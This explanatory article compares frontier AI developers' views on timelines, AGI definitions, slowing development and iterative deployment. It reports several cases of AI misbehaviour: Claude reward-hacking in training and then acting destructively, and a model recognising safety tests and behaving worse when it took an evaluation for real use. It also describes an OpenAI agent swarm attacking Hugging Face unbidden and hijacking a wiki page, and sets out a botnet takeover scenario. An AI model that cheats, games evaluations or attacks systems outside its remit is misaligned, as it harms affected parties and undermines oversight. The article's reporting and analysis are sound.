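# Where frontier AI developers agree and disagree on timelines and social impact

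## The companies, where they state their views, and what their terms mean

Frontier developers are the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model here is a large program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that programmers wrote. Few companies can afford the computing power needed to train one of the best. Frontier developers publish a great deal about where the technology is going: their executives write essays and give interviews, their researchers write safety reports, and their lawyers and policy staff write to governments and, more recently, to investors. Most of them expect AI to change science, work and security greatly, but they disagree about when this will happen, how smooth the change will be and what governments should do. Some of the disagreement is about what terms mean.

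### Which companies count

There is no official list of frontier AI developers. Legislators have tended to define them by the computing power used to train their models. California's SB 53, a transparency law of 2025, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise proposes compulsory testing for models above a compute threshold. The compute used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do.

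In late 2026, nine companies are central to the debate. Few people would dispute including Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta and xAI also train large models on their own computing clusters. xAI, which makes Grok, now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX and is often called SpaceXAI. Microsoft is a less obvious choice because it is best known in AI as OpenAI's long-time backer and cloud supplier, but it also develops its own models. Mistral, based in Paris, is included mainly because it is Europe's leading developer. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba release many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run, so their views on openness and control matter even when their models trail the best American ones.

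These rivals also hold shares in one another and supply one another. Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the price of its share offering in November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and Alphabet (Google's parent) and Microsoft bought more shares in a private placement alongside the offering. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI, according to the Hindustan Times's *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It has also warned investors that the big cloud companies it relies on sell competing models, as NDTV Profit noted in *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. An executive who promotes AI in general is therefore often also promoting a competitor in which the company holds shares, or a customer that buys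 its computing power.

### Where they state their views

The same company can sound quite different in an essay and in a share prospectus, because the two have different readers and carry different penalties for errors.

| Document | Main readers | Legal weight | Commercial pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive essay | The public, lawmakers, staff and recruits | Usually light | Towards the importance of the company's work, and towards rules it can live with |
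| Interview or earnings call | Journalists, customers, investors | Light for interviews, heavier for calls with shareholders | Towards confidence and a quotable line |
| Policy submission (a formal reply to a government consultation) | Officials | Lying to a US agency about a material fact can be a crime; a bad policy argument is not | Towards rules that cost rivals more |
| System card (the safety and test report that accompanies a new model) | Researchers, customers, regulators | Growing, as transparency laws come in | Towards showing that the model is fit for sale |
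| Share prospectus | Investors | Heaviest | Both ways: growth sells shares, and listed risks head off lawsuits |

Developers say the most about timelines and social impact in essays, where they are also least constrained by form. Amodei published his with a legislative proposal and a policy framework on job losses, and promised "substantial financial backing" for both, so the essay is both a serious argument and the start of a lobbying campaign. Critics such as Hanna and Bender (2025) go further, arguing in *The Myth of AGI* that talk of human-level AI helps technology companies raise capital and avoid accountability. This is a reason to discount such claims, but it doesn't show that any particular one is false. The criticism also fits some essays poorly. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, says that no laboratory has solved the safety problem well enough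 to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. That statement would be awkward for OpenAI if the company then scaled at full speed, though a cynic could still read it as advertising for a powerful product.

In November 2026 Tim Genewein, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published an essay on what might follow human-level AI. The Russian technology site iXBT credited the essay to Google DeepMind in the headline of *Что будет после AGI* (2026) and named Genewein only in the text. A researcher's essay is good evidence of what people inside a company take seriously, but weaker evidence of what the company would endorse.

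A prospectus is the document in which a company offers its shares to the public, and in the United States it forms part of a registration statement on Form S-1. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue the company over an untrue statement of material fact or a misleading omission in it, generally without proving that the company meant to deceive. Investors can also sue over a misleading essay or interview, but they normally have to show intent or recklessness. SB 53 slightly reduces this difference by forbidding frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk in any format, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

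Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has legal weight, but its cover carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy. The law holds a company responsible for the facts it states, such as revenue and contracts, and for sincerely holding the opinions it gives, but does not punish a forecast merely for turning out wrong. A prospectus is therefore a very good source on what a company has promised to spend, but a mediocre one on when it expects human-level AI.

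The law also distorts what goes into a prospectus. Companies list every risk they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out to CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A warning about catastrophe is therefore weak evidence of how likely the company thinks catastrophe is. The listed risks are also risks to shareholders, and Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that risks to everyone else get very little space. Anthropic declined to comment for the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), citing the quiet-period rules that restrict what it may say before a listing. Silence during those months does not necessarily mean that a company has changed its mind.

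### What the terms mean

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but each company defines it differently. OpenAI's charter, which Hanna and Bender quote, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than the general definition because the systems must outperform people, and do so with little supervision. It is also less strict, because they need to do this only for "most" work, and unpaid work doesn't count. It is unclear how the definition treats nursing and plumbing, which are economically valuable but which no chatbot can do. iXBT describes Genewein's subject as AI that handles practically any intellectual task at a human level, a definition based on breadth of ability, regardless of wages. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said, in a remark that Hanna and Bender also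 quote, that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition".

OpenAI does not always use "AGI" to mean a threshold. Pachocki lists a "personal AGI" for everyone among the company's goals, which makes AGI sound something like a product. He also doubts that humans are the right standard for measuring AI, because he thinks machine intelligence differs too much from ours for direct comparison. In his view, AI can be very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses enough human abilities, even if it doesn't surpass all of them. If he is right, the date when AI catches up with people at everything could be one of the less important dates.

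Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he means AI that is better than leading experts in most fields and can work alone for long periods. He envisions many copies working at once, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition requires more skill than AGI does, but perhaps less breadth. For example, a system that designed new drugs but could not learn a card game by watching for a few minutes might meet Amodei's definition but fail a strict test of generality.

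Superintelligence traditionally means AI that far exceeds the best human ability in most fields. Genewein defines it as AI that would reliably beat large teams of specialists at tasks that take people years. According to Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*, he also treats progress as a continuum, where AGI and superintelligence are regions with no single threshold between them.

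American politics has recently made the word "superintelligence" more ambiguous. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* noted that he gave the new term the old one's existing statutory meaning, which may be broad enough to include a spam filter. Zuckerberg and Musk then used "super intelligence" on their third-quarter earnings calls, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept to "AI", according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates prospectuses, will make the term mandatory, though The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes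 several legal obstacles. From October 2026 onwards, an American executive who says "super intelligence" may mean superintelligence in the earlier sense or simply AI.

An assistant is an AI system that answers questions or drafts text on request and leaves any action to a person. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and choosing its own next actions. If a customer asks about a late parcel, an assistant drafts a reply, while an agent looks up the order, finds that the courier lost the parcel, issues the refund and writes to the customer. The same model can be either, depending on the tools and permissions its user grants it.

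A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, made the measure popular. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results, roughly

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t the time a person needs, h the horizon and b a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Take b = 1 and h = 4 hours: on one-hour tasks the model then succeeds 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%, of the time. So one and the same model has a four-hour horizon at 50% and a one-hour horizon at 80%, and anyone who quotes a horizon without its success rate has left out half the number. The hours are also human hours. The model itself may finish in minutes.

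Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems improving the next AI systems, which then do so faster. Under the strict definition, which Fortune (2026) describes in its report on an Anthropic post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, systems design, build and train their own successors without people. Pachocki uses a looser definition, in which machines play a growing role in their own development, and he wants people to stay part of the process. Genewein includes AI that improves chip designs and AI that produces its own training data, as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it reached superhuman play by learning from its own games. Amodei writes that models already produce most of the code at major AI companies. RSI has therefore begun under a loose definition but not under the strict one, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether it has begun.

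### False disagreement and false agreement

Different definitions of "AGI" cause more confusion when dates are attached. Suppose two executives both expect AI to do expert-level work at a computer by 2030 and to have every human cognitive ability, including scientific invention, by 2036. If one uses "AGI" for the first milestone and the other uses it for the second, they will give dates of 2030 and 2036. Headlines would then report a six-year disagreement, although the executives differ only in how they define the term.

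Now suppose both executives say "AGI by 2030", each keeping their earlier definition. Their forecasts sound the same but may differ by years. Every human cognitive ability includes the abilities behind expert computer work, so the second executive must expect expert-level computer work by 2030 at the latest and very likely sooner, perhaps in 2027. They may be three years apart on the milestone that matters most to an accountant or a programmer, and further apart on scientific invention, since the first executive has said nothing about it. In both cases, asking each executive to date the two milestones separately would show whether they agree.

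In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on, also said that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or named a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes, so it is unclear whether they meant the same thing. Naming a test would have helped only somewhat, because a model's score can depend on how the test is run. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 62.7% through the testers' standard software and 99.9% through an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

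### Capability, use and social change

Even when the terms are defined, "When will AI transform the economy?" combines three questions: when a capability exists, when people use it widely, and when society changes as a result. The answers can be decades apart.

OpenAI's example is the Turing test, which a machine passes by conversing well enough to be taken for a human. Machines have passed the popular version, and *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes how strange it seemed that daily life "just kept going".

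If computing costs fall at the rate Genewein projects, a capability could exist in 2027 but remain too expensive for nearly everyone until the 2030s. He calculates that a task that needs $1 billion of computing today might need only $1,000 worth in ten years if trends hold. That is about a fourfold fall each year, which is slightly more cautious than the trends he cites. Chips give 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, and training methods become three to six times as efficient, which together would cut costs at least 4.5-fold a year.

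Institutions add further delay. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to pass American and European regulators. A drug that an AI designed in 2027 would therefore reach pharmacies around 2035, unless the rules change or the drug is good enough to qualify for faster approval. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI to electricity in rural America in the 1920s, which transformed households slowly and unevenly as power lines reached them.

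Wide use does not guarantee measurable change either. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Tech Portal, so plenty of customers are paying. Yet Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, says AI has brought no financial payoff to American companies outside the technology sector. Both can be true, at least for a while, if firms are still paying to learn how to use AI.

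AI can also affect society before most people use it. One attacker with a very capable model can force banks and hospitals to rebuild their defences before most of their staff have used anything like it, and Amodei argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has already disrupted cybersecurity worldwide. He also suspects that public hostility to datacentres is an outlet for wider economic fears about AI. If so, people are reacting to job losses that they expect but, for the most part, have not yet seen.

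## Anthropic: very capable AI is near and its development should be slowed

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. One of them, Benjamin Mann, later said they left because they felt safety was not the priority at OpenAI, according to El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas*. Anthropic, and Amodei in particular, has since had to explain why people so worried about AI are building it. Amodei now thinks developers should slow down, and his argument has four premises: AI gets steadily more capable as developers put more computing power into it, AI now helps build the next AI, governments move much more slowly than the technology, and the danger depends on how carefully people build these systems. If all four are true, there is little time to prepare and more time would help, so it is worth developing AI more slowly.

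### The four premises

Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay of January 2026, describes a "smooth, unyielding increase" in ability, even as the public swings between excitement and disappointment. Three years earlier, models had struggled with primary-school arithmetic. By January, some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI. If this continues, he expects AI to be better than people at essentially everything within a few years, though he says it may not continue. The weak step in this argument is from measured skills to everything, because scaling laws cover the cognitive skills that researchers can measure, and it is hard to write a test for, say, knowing which research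 project deserves five years of someone's life.

The premise about AI building AI refers to a loose form of recursive self-improvement, in which Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and so helps the company finish the next Claude sooner. In January Amodei thought this loop was "gathering steam month by month", and by September he considered it the main reason for a sharp acceleration across the industry. Much of his evidence comes from inside Anthropic.

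Amodei argued in June that institutions move slowly compared with AI. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls powerful AI. Passing laws early is difficult too, because people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem he cites as the Collingridge dilemma. Anthropic has had a version of this problem with its own voluntary safety rules. He says requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while the rules leave out some of the biggest risks.

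The argument depends most on the premise that people can change the size of the risk. If developers' choices made no difference, a tiny risk would be no reason to slow down, and an overwhelming one would be a reason to stop altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

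He defends this premise more fully in the January essay, where he argues against two opposing views. The first is that AI does what its developers train it to do, so there is nothing to fear. The second is that training will inevitably produce AI that seeks power, because power helps with almost any goal and a model that practises pursuing many goals will learn this. Amodei thinks people who hold the second view mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. In his account, a model learns a vast range of humanlike characters from the text it is trained on, and later training selects among them, sometimes badly.

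In one Anthropic experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat and then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and afterwards behaved destructively in other ways too, as if, according to Amodei, it had decided that it was a "bad person". The wider bad behaviour went away when the researchers instead asked Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the environments. This supports the premise, since a small choice of wording by the developers changed how Claude behaved. It is not very reassuring, though, because few people would have guessed in advance which wording was safe.

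Developers also need to know whether a choice has worked, and tests may not show this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of its pre-release safety tests as tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered the inner workings of a test model so that it would treat an evaluation as real use, the model behaved worse. So even if careful development greatly reduces the risk, developers may not be able to tell how much remains.

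### From the promise of AI to a slowdown

Amodei has not always concluded that AI development should be slowed. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay, described what powerful AI could do if everything went right, including 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He explained that he concentrates on risks because they are all that stands between humanity and a very good future. He still acknowledges the harm of delay. If AI can cure diseases, people will die while developers wait, and he has often given this as his reason for working on AI at all. In September he added that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure just a few years later.

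Amodei's January essay added the dangers, which he sorted into five kinds: AI systems that pursue their own aims, terrorists and other individuals using AI to kill on a large scale, governments or companies using it to seize power, economic disruption, and the side effects of very rapid change. In his plainest statement against slowing down, he called stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the method for building it is so simple that if one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast. He added that authoritarian countries would continue even if every company in the democracies held back, and that nobody had a way to make them stop.

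Amodei allowed for one exception, "a slight moderation" of the pace. He thought democracies could gain a lead of a few years by refusing to sell advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and could use some of that time to build more carefully. At home he mainly wanted transparency laws, followed by stricter rules if stronger evidence of danger appeared. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that in this part Amodei caricatured people more worried than himself and then affirmed his commitment to racing.

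By June Amodei thought that the stronger evidence had arrived, chiefly in the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. He no longer thought transparency was enough for now, and called for compulsory tests like those aircraft must pass, with a government power to block releases. He still did not want to go much further. He wrote that the most powerful systems might one day resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, but that lawmakers should not act prematurely. Blocking a release also delays only a product, because the developer can keep training the next model.

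He took that further step three months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outside evaluators confirm it.

### Why he changed his mind

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models. Amodei still thinks this made little sense at the time, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or do much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment (whether an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two,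 if used well, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would spend the time on more careful operations, alignment, longer testing, and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model.

Amodei says two developments convinced him that a slowdown was now necessary as well as useful. One is that AI is doing more of the work of building AI, which has made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026. The other is the incident in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

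Both developments are reasons to want a slowdown, but his main objection in January was that nobody could bring one about, and the recipe for powerful AI was no harder to copy in September. He responds with a three-step plan. Evaluators would work inside each company and check that it keeps its promises, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Meanwhile, he wants to keep China behind with chip controls, better protection against theft, and measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. The January essay also treated a lead over China as a buffer, but he now proposes to use much more of it.

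Amodei has some evidence that rivals might cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably within days. But agreeing in public is easy, and it did not commit either man to a slower schedule. In November Amodei still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He has withdrawn only the January claim about substantial slowing.

His verdict on 2023 is also hard to reconcile with his premise that institutions are slow. If Congress needs years to act, a pause in 2023 could have helped Congress even if it did nothing for alignment researchers. He also counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down now. The June essay suggests a reply, that lawmakers who could not yet see what form the danger would take would have written bad rules. This is a fair point about detailed safety standards, but it is less convincing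 about things that take years to build under any rules, such as a testing agency with experienced staff.

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of essays by technology executives, suspects that commercial interest shaped the plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei means what he says, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". A leading company does gain if all companies agree to slow down together. Karpf also accuses Amodei of trusting the industry to regulate itself. This charge is weaker, because Amodei asks governments in the September essay to require evaluators at the other companies, and in November he outlined legislation that would bind Anthropic too. The conflict of interest remains, but it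 does not settle whether the plan is good, since a sincerely worried leader would probably propose much the same thing.

### The race to the top

Anthropic justifies building powerful AI, which it fears, with a founding strategy that Amodei calls a "race to the top". The company hopes that if it builds carefully and still succeeds, its rivals will move towards safer practices, making the whole industry less dangerous than it would have been without Anthropic.

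Amodei says that part of the mechanism is hiring. If an engineer turns down other companies because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks the engineer to tell them why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists can have the same effect. Rivals can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and he says that some have adopted parts of Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written statement of values.

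The mechanism is plausible, and companies compete hard for researchers. However, the hiring story is Amodei's own recollection, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. Interest in a practice also doesn't guarantee its adoption, particularly when the practice is expensive.

A lead attracts the researchers and customers who make rivals pay attention, but the obvious objection is that rivals are likely to respond by speeding up their own research as well as by copying Anthropic's safety practices. Amodei concedes much of this, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". But he says the strategy never meant rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. He adds that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record,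 though imperfect, justifies the approach. He also says in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

Mowshowitz took up that last concession. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he accepts that the hiring effect is real, but worries that some candidates praise a safety practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters. His main complaint is that Anthropic's "top" is "woefully inadequate". If he is right, Anthropic is raising its competitors to a standard that will not keep anyone safe, while also speeding up their progress towards superintelligence. That would be a bad trade, and an unnecessary one if Anthropic could have the same kind of influence from second place. He also says that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that good operations and moderate caution can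 make the risks small.

Amodei admits only that leading speeds up the field, so Mowshowitz overstates when he writes that Amodei admits to racing towards superintelligence. The footnote still creates a problem for Anthropic. If its strategy works even when it isn't in the lead, the case for leading depends on whether a leader's extra influence is worth the extra speed, and Amodei estimates neither. Until its rivals agree to limits, Anthropic is speeding up a race that Amodei says is going too fast. A coordinated slowdown would ease the problem, because a leader whose rivals had all agreed to limits could set an example without speeding them up.

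### Disagreement inside the company

Many employees called for a slowdown before Amodei did. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,300 people at frontier developers, including senior researchers at Anthropic, signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Some staff had already left, including Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research. He resigned in February and wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most, although El Observador notes that he gave no specific examples.

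On 8 September, a few days before Amodei published his call for a slowdown, Jacob Coxon resigned too. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he gave up his equity to leave, so he had no obvious financial reason to criticise the company. He said the safety work was inadequate given the pressure around it, but he did not call it fake, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

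Coxon's description of Anthropic is close to the one Amodei later rejected in November. He said people there understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. In posts quoted at length in The Tribune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), he called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should launch on its own. He and Amodei agree that American developers should try to reach pacing agreements. But Coxon thinks preventing a global race may take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei doesn't want a pause.

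Two senior researchers who stayed at Anthropic backed parts of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believes Anthropic is trying its best, but said it still lacks a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on course to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing AI systems and was speaking for himself, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also said that more senior employees are more worried.

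Hubinger's figure is compatible with Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks very small, since Hubinger's estimate has to include the chance that people choose badly. The missing plan is harder to reconcile with Amodei's optimism, because it suggests that nobody yet knows what some of the right choices are. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he does not say what evidence would persuade him.

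## OpenAI: society adapts by using AI as it improves

OpenAI has usually argued that if institutions learn slowly, they should start early, with systems weak enough that mistakes have minor consequences. Amodei instead treats slow institutions as a reason to slow AI down. Under OpenAI's approach, which it calls iterative deployment, the company releases a series of steadily better models, watches what people do with each one, and uses what it learns to make the next one safer. Meanwhile, schools, employers and legislators find out what the technology is like before it can do much harm.

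### The case for frequent releases

OpenAI set out this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, three months after it launched ChatGPT. It said that planning in the abstract was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. A school, for example, will struggle to write a sensible rule about AI and homework before any pupil has used AI for homework. If a company kept its work secret until it had built something smarter than people, everyone would have to get everything right the first time. Releasing a series of weaker systems first gives people several attempts and lets them put rules in place while the stakes are fairly low.

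Whether society can adapt this way depends on how AI improves, and OpenAI says it has changed its mind about that. It used to imagine AGI as a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. On that view, weak systems reveal little about AGI, so a careful developer can only prepare by treating them as if they were dangerous. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it at first declined to release. By March 2025, *How we think about safety and alignment* described AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, the current model is the best available guide to the next one, and releasing it helps safety. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

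*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides some of OpenAI's best recent evidence that people learn things from using a model that they don't learn from testing it. The company reported that limited use by its own staff had exposed failures its tests had missed, and that it paused access, built new tests from those failures and then let staff back in. This is weaker evidence for releasing models to the public, because OpenAI's staff were enough to find these problems.

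Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected to where the March 2025 post put the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), he thought it tipped the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI does describe what it might do with a model whose risks were unacceptable, such as limiting it to trusted users, or releasing tools the model had built but not the model itself. It also says the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised. Still, Brundage has a point, because if release is itself a safety measure, withholding a model forgoes a safety benefit, and in a close case that counts in favour of release.

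### What the case assumes

Frequent releases are safer than one large jump only if each model is a small step beyond the last, people can see and undo failures, and they have time to respond before the next model arrives.

OpenAI's own forecasts cast some doubt on whether AI will improve in small steps. In 2023 OpenAI expected that even a transition that began slowly would happen "pretty quickly in the final stages", once AI could speed up its own development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, complained in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that OpenAI had not made clear what it meant by "continuous" progress. The complaint is fair, because progress can be continuous and still too fast for people to learn much from each stage. Release schedules matter too, because if a company uses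 its best models internally for months before releasing them, the public gets several small improvements all at once.

Failures vary in how easily people can undo them. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall open weights that thousands of people have downloaded, or a pathogen that someone made with a model's help. Some failures persist even though people can see them. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman gives social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI, because they exploit people's short-term preferences at the expense of what they want in the long run. People have used these feeds for well over a decade, and by Altman's account they still have this fault.

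The public also depends on developers to report failures it cannot see. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) mentions evidence that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it.

Frequent releases can also shorten the time to adapt that they are meant to provide. If a legislature needs three years to pass a law and a better model appears every four months, about nine will have been released by the time the law passes. Without those releases the legislature would probably not have started, as OpenAI could argue, but its response may still come too late. Altman partly admitted this in an April 2026 statement, writing that society needs time to adjust and that companies and governments must actively build defences, such as protection against new pathogens and more secure software. He called this work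 on resilience an expansion of iterative deployment.

### Why daily life changes less than AI does

Altman has long expected AI to improve much faster than daily life changes. In February 2025, in *Three Observations*, he gave a rough economic model of AI progress. His first observation was that a model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it:

intelligence ≈ log(resources)

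This means every tenfold increase in resources produces about the same improvement, so steady progress requires exponentially growing investment. He also observed that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that each equal gain in intelligence is worth far more than the one before. Together these explain why investors might keep paying.

The claim about value complicates the case for iterative deployment, however. If equal gains in intelligence have ever larger effects, a new model can be a small technical advance and still change society a great deal.

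Altman wrote that the world "will not change all at once; it never does". He expected people to spend 2025 much as they had spent 2024, but thought the long-term changes would be huge. He thought AI might resemble the transistor, which ended up in almost everything while hardly anyone thought about it. He said OpenAI launches products "early and often" partly to give society and the technology time to develop together.

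*The Gentle Singularity*, published four months later, makes stronger claims about the technology and is more reassuring about its effects on people's lives. The singularity is a name for the point at which machines improve so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Altman wrote that this rapid improvement had begun and was turning out much less weird than one might expect, because people quickly get used to each new advance. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes, and he thought that living through the change would feel "impressive but manageable". He compared progress to an exponential curve, which looks vertical ahead and flat behind from wherever you stand.

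Exponential curves do look like this, but the comparison is less comforting than Altman suggests. If AI's capability doubles every year, next year will add as much as all previous years combined, and a parliament will still have only twelve months to deal with it. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when by default it would not be. Altman did say that developers must solve alignment before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. That is more cautious than the rest of his essay, though he did not explain how it fits with learning about safety by releasing models.

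In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI predicted that daily life would still feel "surprisingly constant" despite rapid progress, because the way people live has a lot of inertia. It also called the gap between what AI could do and how most people used it "immense". OpenAI seems to have meant the prediction to be reassuring, but the gap is a problem for its strategy. People cannot adapt to abilities they aren't using, so if most of them treat AI as a better search engine, they will learn little about what is coming from the release of a more capable model.

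Falling prices could close the gap abruptly. OpenAI now estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence had been falling 40-fold a year, four times Altman's figure from February and about ten times the rate that Genewein projects for computing costs. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost $25,000 in a year and $625 in two. Small businesses and small-time criminals would soon be able to afford work that only large companies can afford today.

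OpenAI made five recommendations:

- Frontier developers should agree on safety standards and share what they learn about new risks.
- Public oversight should match what AI can do.
- Governments should help build a "resilience ecosystem", comparable to the software, standards and emergency teams that make up cybersecurity.
- Developers and governments should keep measuring AI's effects, since its effect on jobs, for example, has been hard to predict.
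- Adults should have wide access to AI and be free to use it on their own terms, within broad limits that society sets.

The oversight OpenAI wants depends on how AI develops. If AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, OpenAI expects society to have time to adapt and ordinary policy to work. It puts roughly today's AI in this category and wants few new rules for it. If superintelligence arrives and spreads faster than any earlier technology, OpenAI doubts that ordinary regulation could do much and expects developers to work closely with the governments of several countries. It has also said that the whole field might have to consider slowing down as AI gets closer to recursive self-improvement (RSI).

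### Pachocki's argument in "An Alien Mind"

Ten months later Pachocki argued that "extreme caution" was already necessary. He begins by saying that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, and the result is a system that nobody fully understands. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, somewhat as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they can't explain its behaviour as a whole. OpenAI's large training runs are therefore experiments, and the results sometimes surprise the company.

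A mind produced this way will not necessarily have human values, so developers have to train them in and hope that they hold in situations the training didn't cover. One method rewards a model for behaving well while it pursues goals. This works in the average case but can leave gaps. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but violated the spirit of other values they had been taught. Another method builds on the good behaviour already present in the text a model learns from. With this method, Pachocki worries that intensive training on difficult goals can teach a model to distort its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

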